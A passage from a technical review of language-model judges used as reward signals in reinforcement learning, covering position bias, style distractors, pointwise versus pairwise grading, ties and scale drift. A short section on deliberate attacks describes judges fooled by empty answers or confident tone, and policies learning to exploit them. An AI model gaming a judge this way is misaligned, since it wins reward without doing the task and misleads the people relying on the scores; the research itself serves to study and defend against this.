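*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model gave the same verdict after the order of the two responses was swapped. The model judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Category | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, with reasoning |
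|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Average | 83.4% | 91.3% |

The judge's bonus for a slot may not have shrunk in the Reasoning category, despite the large gain there. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, so working through the problem probably made the difference between the answers clearer to the judge, and the same bonus would then decide fewer verdicts. On Chat Hard, where differences are subtle, a fifth of the verdicts still changed with the order. Having the judge reason first took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as having it answer directly, which is roughly as much as running both orders.

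More reasoning doesn't always reduce position bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found no change in Claude Opus 5's tendency to stick to one position on forced-choice questions when its reasoning effort was raised. Those questions didn't ask it to grade answers, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

Training can also target order effects. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites *J1* as an example of rewarding a judge for both correct and consistent verdicts. But the *J1* accuracies in the previous section imply that its pairwise judges still changed their verdicts when the responses were swapped in about 23% of PPE Correctness pairs at 70B and 39% at 8B.

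### Close pairs matter more in training

Under the logistic model, order should matter most when the answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart.

They argue that the overall rate of changed verdicts therefore understates how well judges rank texts. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order was swapped, and always chose the first text in the rest. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs. Gemma's verdicts on the easier pairs were enough to place most texts roughly where they belonged.

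That is less reassuring for GRPO, because the answers in a group come from the same policy and respond to the same prompt. Many of them will therefore be close in quality, and there may be no easy pairs to keep the ranking accurate.

### Pointwise rewards as a way around the problem

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so it cannot favour whichever answer comes first. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, give this as one reason for training image models on pointwise rewards. They showed three Qwen models pairs of edited images from the MMRB2 benchmark in both orders and had them choose the better image each time. The last column below follows from their other figures, because a judge that changes its verdict when the images are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders.

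| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed | Changed verdicts | Accuracy when the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-9B changed more than half its verdicts when the two responses were swapped, but its accuracy was almost the same in both orders, so comparing accuracies alone would have missed the order effect. The 8B and 72B judges were equally accurate on pairs where their verdicts stayed the same in both orders, and the 8B judge was less accurate overall because its verdicts changed more often. Size may not be the only cause, since the three judges also belong to different generations of Qwen models.

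Bai and colleagues worry that a judge whose preference changes with the order of the images would give a policy contradictory feedback on the same pair. They also prefer pointwise rewards because the number of judge calls grows only in proportion to the group's size, and because comparing only some of the pairs would make an image's reward depend on which images it was compared with.

They still used comparisons to train the reward model. For each of about 4,000 preference pairs, the model scored both images eight times in separate calls. A score for the preferred image received a reward if it was above the other image's mean score by a set margin, and a score for the other image received one if it was below the preferred image's mean by that margin. A wider gap did not increase the reward. With a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model, wider gaps had kept increasing the reward, which drove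 the scores towards the two ends of the scale.

Image models trained on the resulting rewards improved. BAGEL's score on an image-editing benchmark, for instance, rose from 3.37 to 3.91. But Bai and colleagues didn't train an image model on pairwise rewards for comparison, so their case against those rewards is based on the changed verdicts and the extra computation. Scoring images separately also doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell them apart. Qwen3.5-9B gave both images the same score on 56.6% of MMRB2's image-generation pairs before training and on 20.7% after.

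Order can also affect pointwise grading. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the five score descriptions in a rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the description listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each about 20% of the time. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of five.

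The order of the score descriptions seems to shift some answers' scores more than others. An equal shift would do no harm, because a training run normally uses the same judge prompt for every answer. Replacing one fixed order with an average over ten changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, though some of those changes may only have broken ties, since averaged scores seldom tie. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but averaging over three different orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that averaging over ten gave.

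A reference answer puts a second text back into the prompt, so its position could matter too. Xu and colleagues didn't vary that position.

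## Distractor features and deliberate manipulation

Running a comparison in both orders cancels a judge's preference for a slot, but not its preference for a style, because the style moves with the answer. Of the four bus briefings, C was the longest and most confident, and it wrongly claimed that cold weather doesn't affect the range of electric buses. If the judge's task is to grade accuracy, C's tone is a distractor feature, meaning a property that sways the judge although it shouldn't count. A confident tone may be easier for a policy to learn than accuracy, so it matters how much weight a judge gives tone under each protocol.

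### An experiment with restyled answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this directly. They call the error distracted evaluation. Let $p$ be the criterion that the judge has to apply, $p(y)$ how well answer $y$ meets it, and $y_f$ the same answer after a rewrite that adds feature $f$. A judge with verdict $R$ is distracted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

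The definition covers any change in the verdict, so a judge counts as distracted whether it marks an answer down or up for boasting.

The three distractors were assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (more words and more complicated ones) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). A language model rewrote the answers, with instructions to change only the tone and keep any mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot calculates that 15 people boarded a bus, when the right number is 38. The assertive version calls the wrong number "indisputable".

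For the first part of the experiment, Tripathi and colleagues built IFEval-TweakSet, a set of 400 prompts that each combine a question with three formatting rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a required keyword. A program can check these rules, and the researchers told the judge to grade only how well an answer followed them, so tone was clearly irrelevant. The second part used MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers a program can't check. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the loser, and asked the judge again. A flip means the judge now preferred the restyled answer. This measures how much style changes a judge's preference, whether or not the original preference was right.

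The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the pairwise format they could choose either answer or a tie, and the researchers combined the probabilities of those options over both orders of the answers. In the pointwise format they gave a score from 1 to 7, weighted by probability like the ratings of Lee and colleagues. The flip rates below are averages over the three distractors on MT-Bench. The tie rates come from pairs in IFEval-TweakSet that were meant to follow the rules equally well.

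| Judge | Flips, pointwise | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, pointwise | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Restyling the losing answer flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of pointwise ones. The pairwise flip rate rose with model size for Llama judges but fell for Qwen judges.

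The three distractors had almost the same effect on pairwise preferences, with average flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. This is a little odd, because flattery and dense academic prose have little in common. Some of the losing answers came from weak chatbots such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have improved them when rewriting them. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many flips come from the rewriting itself. The similar averages could also be a coincidence, as the rates for assertiveness alone ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% between judges. Both protocols faced the same kind of rewrites, so better writing alone wouldn't explain the gap between 35% for pairwise and 9% for pointwise grading.

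### Robustness and insensitivity

Part of the gap in flip rates could come from pointwise judges being less sensitive to differences between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, but its scores would be useless. Pointwise judges tie far more often than pairwise ones, and a tie can hide the effect of a distractor. If two answers score 6 and 5, and restyling lifts the weaker one to 6, the judge has rewarded the style without flipping its preference.

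Separating the two explanations requires pairs in which one answer really is better. Tripathi and colleagues tested the 70B and 72B judges on pairs in which one answer followed all three formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. They then made the rule-breaking answer assertive. A judge was counted as right only if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so a judge that tied every pair would have scored zero. Without the assertive tone, both protocols identified the better answer, especially when the other answer broke more rules. Adding the assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the answer broke one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

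The pointwise judges detected the broken rules and weren't swayed by the tone, which is good evidence that they aren't simply insensitive to differences between answers. But breaking one rule out of three is a large, clear failure, so this experiment can't establish whether pointwise scores also pick up small differences between competent answers.

One of the published examples makes this harder to judge. The prompt forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive rewrite, which is supposed to follow the rules as well as the original, uses "no" twice. A pointwise judge that gave both answers the same score would have missed a violation, and a pairwise judge that chose the assertive answer would have made a worse mistake than the experiment assumes. This is only one example, and we can't tell from the tie rates how many others are like it.

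Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that pointwise ties can hide real differences. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers with reference labels, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Tying is therefore right for pairs of equal quality, as in IFEval-TweakSet, but wrong for many ordinary pairs.

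A ranking can also be stable without being accurate. Tripathi and colleagues used the verdicts on MT-Bench to compute Elo ratings, which rise when a chatbot wins and rise more when it beats a highly rated opponent. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in each ranking more assertive. With pairwise verdicts, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The shifts were smaller with pointwise scores, but that ranking had a more serious problem than sensitivity to tone. Before any answers were changed, it already placed GPT-4 in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, below Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

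### What "identical scores" means

Tripathi and colleagues define a pointwise tie as two identical scores, but they also describe the scores as probability-weighted averages, which would almost never be identical for two different texts. Tie rates of 85% to 93% suggest that they rounded the averages or used the most likely score instead, but they don't explain how they determined ties.

Rounding could make a biased pointwise judge look robust. Suppose that an assertive tone adds 0.2 points to an answer's weighted score, and that the system rounds scores to whole numbers. If the original scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, the tone changes the rounded score in 20% of cases and leaves a tie in the other 80%. A pairwise judge with an equally slight preference for the tone would choose the assertive answer every time if it always gives its more likely verdict and never declares a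 tie.

The rounding also matters in training. Suppose a group contains eight equally good answers, four of them assertive. If a pointwise judge gives the assertive answers 6.2 and the plain ones 6.0, their advantages in GRPO are +1 and −1. If a pairwise judge always prefers an assertive answer to a plain one and otherwise declares a tie, the assertive answers win 79% of their comparisons and the plain ones 21%, counting a tie as half a win. The advantages are again +1 and −1, so without rounding, pointwise grading favors assertive answers as strongly as pairwise grading does in this group. With rounding, all eight answers usually get the same score, in which case the group has no effect on the policy.

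Most groups also contain differences in substance, and in those groups unrounded scores work better than win counts. If the scores range from 3 to 8, an extra 0.2 for tone barely changes the advantages, whereas with win counts the same small preference can decide every close comparison.

### Why contrast magnifies style

When two answers have the same substance, style is the main difference left to judge. In the logistic model from the previous section, a bonus for style works like the bonus for coming first, except that it stays with the restyled answer in both orders, so averaging the orders doesn't remove it. With a style bonus of 0.8, a judge that always outputs its more probable verdict would choose the restyled answer unless the plain one was better by more than 0.8. This roughly matches Tripathi and colleagues' finding that the assertive tone misled the judge most when an answer broke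 only one or two rules.

However, a pointwise judge with a style bonus of the same size would also score the restyled answer higher, unless rounding hid the difference. Comparison is worse in itself only if the judge gives style more weight when it sees both answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Comparative Trap* that it does. They compare the judge to an interviewer hiring a research engineer, who sees two candidates together and picks the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills. Fluency is easy to compare on the spot, whereas judging technical skill requires assessing each candidate separately. They also cite psychological studies in which people choosing between options concentrated on a few superficial features.

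### Pairs built to fool a judge

Jeong and colleagues compared the protocols on 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and on 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. One instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the other lists uses of AI from self-driving cars to fraud detection. In the pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list for its breadth.

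The table shows how well the four judges tested on both sets agreed with human judgments. The columns headed "separate critiques" refer to the remedy described below.

| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, separate critiques | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | MT-Bench, separate critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
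| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges did better on the adversarial pairs when they scored each answer alone, and better on MT-Bench when they compared two answers. On the adversarial pairs, the gap between the two methods was much smaller for the stronger judges. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was misled in nearly two-thirds of its comparisons, and 2 points, or about six pairs, for GPT-4o.

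Rounding can't explain these adversarial results, because the pointwise scores for LLMBar were unrounded weighted averages and every pair had a winner. On MT-Bench, the judges gave single scores that could tie, which put the pointwise protocol at a disadvantage. But pairwise grading also did better on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, where the researchers used weighted averages and allowed no ties. Its lead ranged from 3.6 points for GPT-4o to 12.3 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

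Jeong and colleagues then had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong verdict, and in 64 the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. The count depends on the assessment of two of the researchers, but it suggests that judges often identify a flaw and then give it too little weight.

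### Reading each answer alone before comparing

In their remedy, PREPAIR, the judge first writes a critique of each answer in a call that contains only that answer. It then sees both answers with their critiques in a final call and picks the better one. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. In the example about artificial intelligence, the judge noted in its critique of the list that the instruction asked for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

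The improvement could have come from the extra writing, so Jeong and colleagues also had the judge write the same kind of critiques with both answers in view. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 37.6% this way, and GPT-4o-mini reached 68.7%, compared with 78.1% when it critiqued the answers separately. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the answers separately. This is the best evidence that seeing the other answer changes how a judge weighs an answer, because the judge ends by comparing the two answers in all of these conditions.

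Simply asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered the accuracy of all four GPT judges on the adversarial pairs, by between 0.6 and 5 points. Tripathi and colleagues did not have their judges write out any reasoning, which they name as a limitation. The results for PREPAIR suggest that reasoning with both answers in view would not have been enough to protect those judges, although no model in either experiment had the long reasoning modes of more recent ones.

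Another remedy, which doesn't require reading each answer separately, is to have the judge write criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the answers. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost as much as PREPAIR did, and using both raised it to 58.3%. Prometheus-2-7B, a judge trained for grading, had the same weakness as the general models. It scored 48.9% pointwise and 39.2% pairwise on the adversarial pairs, and PREPAIR raised its pairwise accuracy to 48.6%.

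On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points with PREPAIR and GPT-4 lost 2.6, while the other two judges gained slightly. PREPAIR adds modest computation if the system stores each critique and reuses it. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, or 56 in both orders, and PREPAIR adds eight critiques, though it also lengthens each comparison prompt.

### Newer judges and other features

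Tripathi and colleagues left out closed models, partly because GPT models had written or edited the test answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several as pairwise judges that gave reasons with their verdicts. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. A judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. In a subsample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while all the judges except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Closed models can be distracted too, but Soumik had no pointwise condition, so his results don't show whether scoring the answers separately would have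 helped.

Two pairwise studies seem to conflict on length. On pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, Soumik measured a preference of 0.44 for the longer answer in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (0.12). Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including these three, and found that the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

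The contrast probably comes from the kind of pair each test used. MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots and differ in many ways besides length, so a judge could reward padding when all else is equal and still show only a weak overall correlation. Reinforcement learning is closer to Soumik's test, because the policy can learn to add length without adding substance.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found a similar difference between the protocols in judges that grade recorded speech. They changed one property of a recording at a time and averaged the pairwise verdicts over both presentation orders. When they raised the volume by 6 decibels, all five pairwise judges favoured the louder version, which won 58% of comparisons on average. SQ-LLM, one of those judges, gave the two versions identical pointwise scores. Given two sentences with the same meaning,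 the pairwise judges chose the more richly worded one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. The pointwise scores showed no consistent preference.

However, a speaker's emotional delivery significantly changed the scores of four of the five pointwise judges in that test. Huo and colleagues often attributed unchanged scores to weak or coarse scoring, so insensitivity may also explain the unchanged scores for speech.

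Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, saw the same mismatch without adding a distractor. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in both formats. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, respectively, yet both models regularly picked a winner when they compared the answers directly. The scores averaged more than 9, which left little room to score the better answer higher.

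People don't follow a simple pattern either. Bansal and colleagues report that their annotators rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when they compared answers, the opposite of what Jeong and colleagues would predict. In the example described earlier, people did the opposite of Bansal's annotators, preferring the denser answer in a comparison and marking it down when they rated it alone.

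### Empty answers and deliberate attacks

All of these distractors differ between the two answers. A feature that both answers share should matter much less, even if it affects their scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), pointwise scores shifted greatly with the language of the answer, but the better of two answers usually scored at least as high as the worse one in each language. For the Llama 3 judge, this held for 87.6% of chat pairs in English, 85.6% in Russian and 85.4% in Italian. A shared shift does no harm in GRPO unless the policy can choose the feature, for example by switching language in only some of its answers.

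Pointwise grading seems easier than pairwise grading for a policy or a person to manipulate. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) reports that attacks raised absolute scores more easily than they swayed comparisons. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges grading single answers sometimes accepted answers with no real content.

These results don't contradict those of Tripathi and Jeong, because they involve a different kind of manipulated answer. A restyled answer often has nearly as much substance as its competitor, so comparing the two draws attention to style. An empty answer has no substance, which should be obvious when a judge compares it with a real one. A pointwise judge has no second answer that could reveal this emptiness or make a plain, correct answer look dull. On this evidence, pointwise grading better resists attractive style, while pairwise grading better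 resists text that earns a high score without answering the question.

None of these experiments trained a policy against the judges, and training could weaken either kind of resistance. Comparison protects against empty answers only when the pair includes a real answer. If the judge compares only answers from the same group, and the policy has learned to write empty ones, both answers in a pair may be empty and one can still win. Comparing each answer with a fixed anchor of good quality would keep a real answer in every comparison.

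## Ties, saturation and scale drift in pointwise grading

Even if a confident tone doesn't sway a pointwise judge, its reward can still be useless, because training needs scores that differ when the answers differ in quality. Two answers of unequal quality may tie because the scale has too few steps between them. Scores may also saturate, with most of a group getting the top or bottom score. Finally, the scale may drift between calls, so that an 8 in one call stands for better work than an 8 in another.

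### From scores to advantages

If all eight answers in a group score 8, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The sampling and the eight judge calls still use as much compute as they would for any other group.

If seven answers score 8 and one scores 9, the mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The 9 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each 8 gets −0.38. In general, when one answer in a group of $G$ scores above the others and the others tie, the advantages are

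$$A_{\text{top}} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{rest}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

The size of the gap still makes no difference, so a one-point error by the judge counts as much as a real four-point gap.

Such slips can do damage even when they are uncommon. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives an 8 in 90% of calls and a 9 in the other 10%. All eight tie in 43% of groups, which is the right result. In 38% of groups exactly one answer gets a 9, and the update strongly reinforces it even though it is no better than the others. The remaining groups have two or more undeserved 9s.

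Scores can also saturate. When most answers score 10 out of 10, a better answer can't score higher, so only a lower score can separate the group. In a group of seven 10s and one 9, the 9 gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the judge found a real flaw or made a mistake.

### Why the problem grows as the policy improves

Unless every score in a group ties, the squared advantages always add up to the size of the group. GRPO therefore gives a group the same total weight whether its scores differ because of quality or because of noise. If the answers' true quality has variance $V_q$ within the group and the judge's noise has variance $V_n$, the share that reflects quality is roughly

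$$\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_n}.$$

If a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores. That share falls to 50% when the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 points, and to 20% when it is 0.25 points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this "discriminative collapse". They train agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning and argue that a policy's answers to one prompt become more alike as it improves. A pointwise judge then scores them all in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The judge's noise doesn't shrink with the band, so dividing by the scores' small standard deviation magnifies the noise until it dominates the update.

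To illustrate this, they scored the answers in one training group repeatedly and found that the noise was about as large as the spread between answers. Their description suggests that they measured this spread in a single round of scoring. If so, it already included the noise, and there was hardly any real difference between the answers. This single example can't establish how often this happens or how early in training.

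Comparing answers only partly solves the problem. Judges also do little better than chance when comparing nearly identical answers, and win counts, like scores, are divided by the standard deviation. But comparison can remove the noise that comes from a different standard in each call, which is why ArenaRL replaces scores with a tournament.

### Drift between calls

Researchers usually measure the noise by having a judge grade the same answer several times with the same prompt and settings. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight judges decide three times whether each summary was consistent with its source article. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.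 When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, the two Qwen judges were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unsteady on fluency.

Scores for whole answers also vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, across ten scores per answer from a range of judges, at least 20% of the scores differed from the answer's most frequent score. Yagubyan found that 44.7% of the variance in 50 rounds of pointwise scoring was noise within the same question, while 55.3% came from differences between questions. He concludes that a single 8 against a single 9 isn't reliable evidence of a difference in quality. Noise makes up a larger share of the variance in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the differences between questions and leaves the noise.

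A judge can be much steadier when it has definite facts to check. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, the judge GPT-OSS-120B gave 86% to 90% of answers the same score in all five runs. The average score of each tested model varied by less than 0.002.

Comparisons also vary between calls, and a steady average can hide this. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an unchanged rerun of the pairwise judge in Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges compared chatbot answers on MT-Bench, their alphas were only 0.27 to 0.56. That task differed from grading summaries, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are less steady than scores.

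Switching off random sampling makes the verdicts repeatable, but it didn't make them more accurate in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test. Accuracy on the summaries was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average sampled run, which is within the usual variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

### Drift between judge versions

Replacing the judge during a training run also replaces its scale. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese student essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same provider.

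| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. In four cases, a measure of agreement with the human scores also changed, but a shift in the average alone can change that measure. The correlation with the human scores, which such a shift does not affect, changed by 0.03 or less in every case. Sunkavalli notes that many names for hosted models don't refer to a fixed version, so a scale can change even if the developer's code doesn't. One provider withdrew a judge halfway through the study.

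Scoring a small fixed set of essays with both the old and the new judge can reveal such a shift. A set of 20 essays would have given at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

### Drift as the answers change

The scale can also drift when the judge stays the same and the answers get better. Sunkavalli tested whether judges were stricter with good essays than with weak ones, using English essays graded by two trained people. He sorted the essays by one person's grades and compared the judges' grades with the other person's, so that errors in the sorting couldn't create a false difference in strictness. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges' grades fell further below the human grades as the essays improved. The third set didn't show this, and the fourth showed the reverse.

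Where the pattern holds, an improving policy gets smaller and smaller score increases for further improvements, and its scores bunch together. The essays came from students rather than a policy in training, so they are evidence about the scale but don't show how quickly the pattern would affect a real training run.

### What cancels within a group

GRPO removes drift that shifts or stretches every score in a group equally. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under such drift, the advantages are the same as if the judge had returned each answer's true quality.

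| Drift | Effect on the advantages |
|---|---|
| The judge is stricter on all prompts, or on one prompt | None |
| A new judge version takes over between two training steps | The overall shift cancels, but any change in ranking remains |
| A new judge version takes over partway through a group | The shift remains, because it affects only some of the answers |
| The judge applies a new standard in each call | The differences between calls remain |
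| The scale squeezes the answers in a group together | The squeeze cancels if it is even, but the judge's noise counts for more |

The proof assumes a judge without noise, so it does not cover the last row. If the scale halves the distances between answers but the noise stays the same size, dividing by the standard deviation restores the distances and doubles the noise.

Sunkavalli's essay scores give a rough idea of the proportions. Excluding differences between the essays themselves, 45% of the variance came from how strict each judge was, overall or on a particular essay topic. This part would cancel if one judge graded a whole group. Another 36% came from lasting disagreements between judges about particular essays, and 19% came from variation between repeated calls to the same judge. Neither of these cancels, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces only the 19%.

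Drift that cancels in GRPO can still matter elsewhere in a training run. PPO trains a second network to predict reward, so after a sudden drop of 133 points every answer would score below the prediction until the network adjusted. Drift can also change the weight of fixed bonuses, such as the 1 that Wang, Zhu and colleagues add to the reward when an answer has the required format. If a new judge halves the spread of its scores, such a bonus counts for twice as much relative to them.

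### Using the judge's probabilities

The simplest way to fix ties is to replace the judge's most likely score with its expected score, the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, which Lee and colleagues used in direct-RLAIF.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much it helps to use a judge's expected score instead of its most likely one. In their illustration, a judge rates two short stories from 1 to 5. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 3.84 and 3.31, which breaks the tie. They then had four judges rate answers from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, with and without a brief written explanation before the score. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

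| Judge | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, expected score | With reasoning, most likely score | With reasoning, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement without reasoning comes from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the expected score favoured the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Breaking ties this way would add 3.7 and 6.7 points, close to the observed gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

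Using the expected score also changes how pairwise and pointwise grading compare. GPT-4o reached 90.5% in its best pairwise setting, only 2.5 points above its pointwise result, while Llama-3.1-8B's best pairwise result, 76.8%, was 2.5 points below its pointwise one.

Adding steps to the scale doesn't reliably reduce ties or improve accuracy if the system still takes the most likely score. With 99 steps instead of 9, GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell to 24%, but its accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps the judges kept using a few familiar numbers.

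Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't use the scores to train a policy, and finer scores have a drawback in training. A tie is the right verdict when two answers are equally good, but a judge gets no credit for ties on RewardBench because every pair in it has a preferred answer. In training, eight equally good answers might get expected scores between 7.98 and 8.02, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Without that division, the advantages would stay as small as the differences in score.

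### Why written reasoning narrows the scores

The table above also shows that expected scores helped much less when the judge wrote an explanation before the score. Once a judge has written "the briefing ignores the cost of chargers, which is a serious omission", most of the probability is already on low scores. The probabilities reflect only that explanation, though the judge might have written a different one and given a different score.

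Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing. On their nine-point scale, GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of compression in a judge trained for grading. They trained a pointwise generative reward model on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3, had it reason before labelling each answer, and used the probability of the positive label as the reward.

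| Probability of the positive label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 42.3% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 11.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 46.0% |

Because 88% of the rewards are near 0 or 1, two good answers may get 0.98 and 0.99, and we can learn little from such a small gap about how they differ. The rewards are saturated even though they can take any value between 0 and 1. However, the figures pool answers to many prompts, and some answers really are clearly good or clearly bad. We also can't tell from these figures how often all the answers in one group get rewards near the same end.

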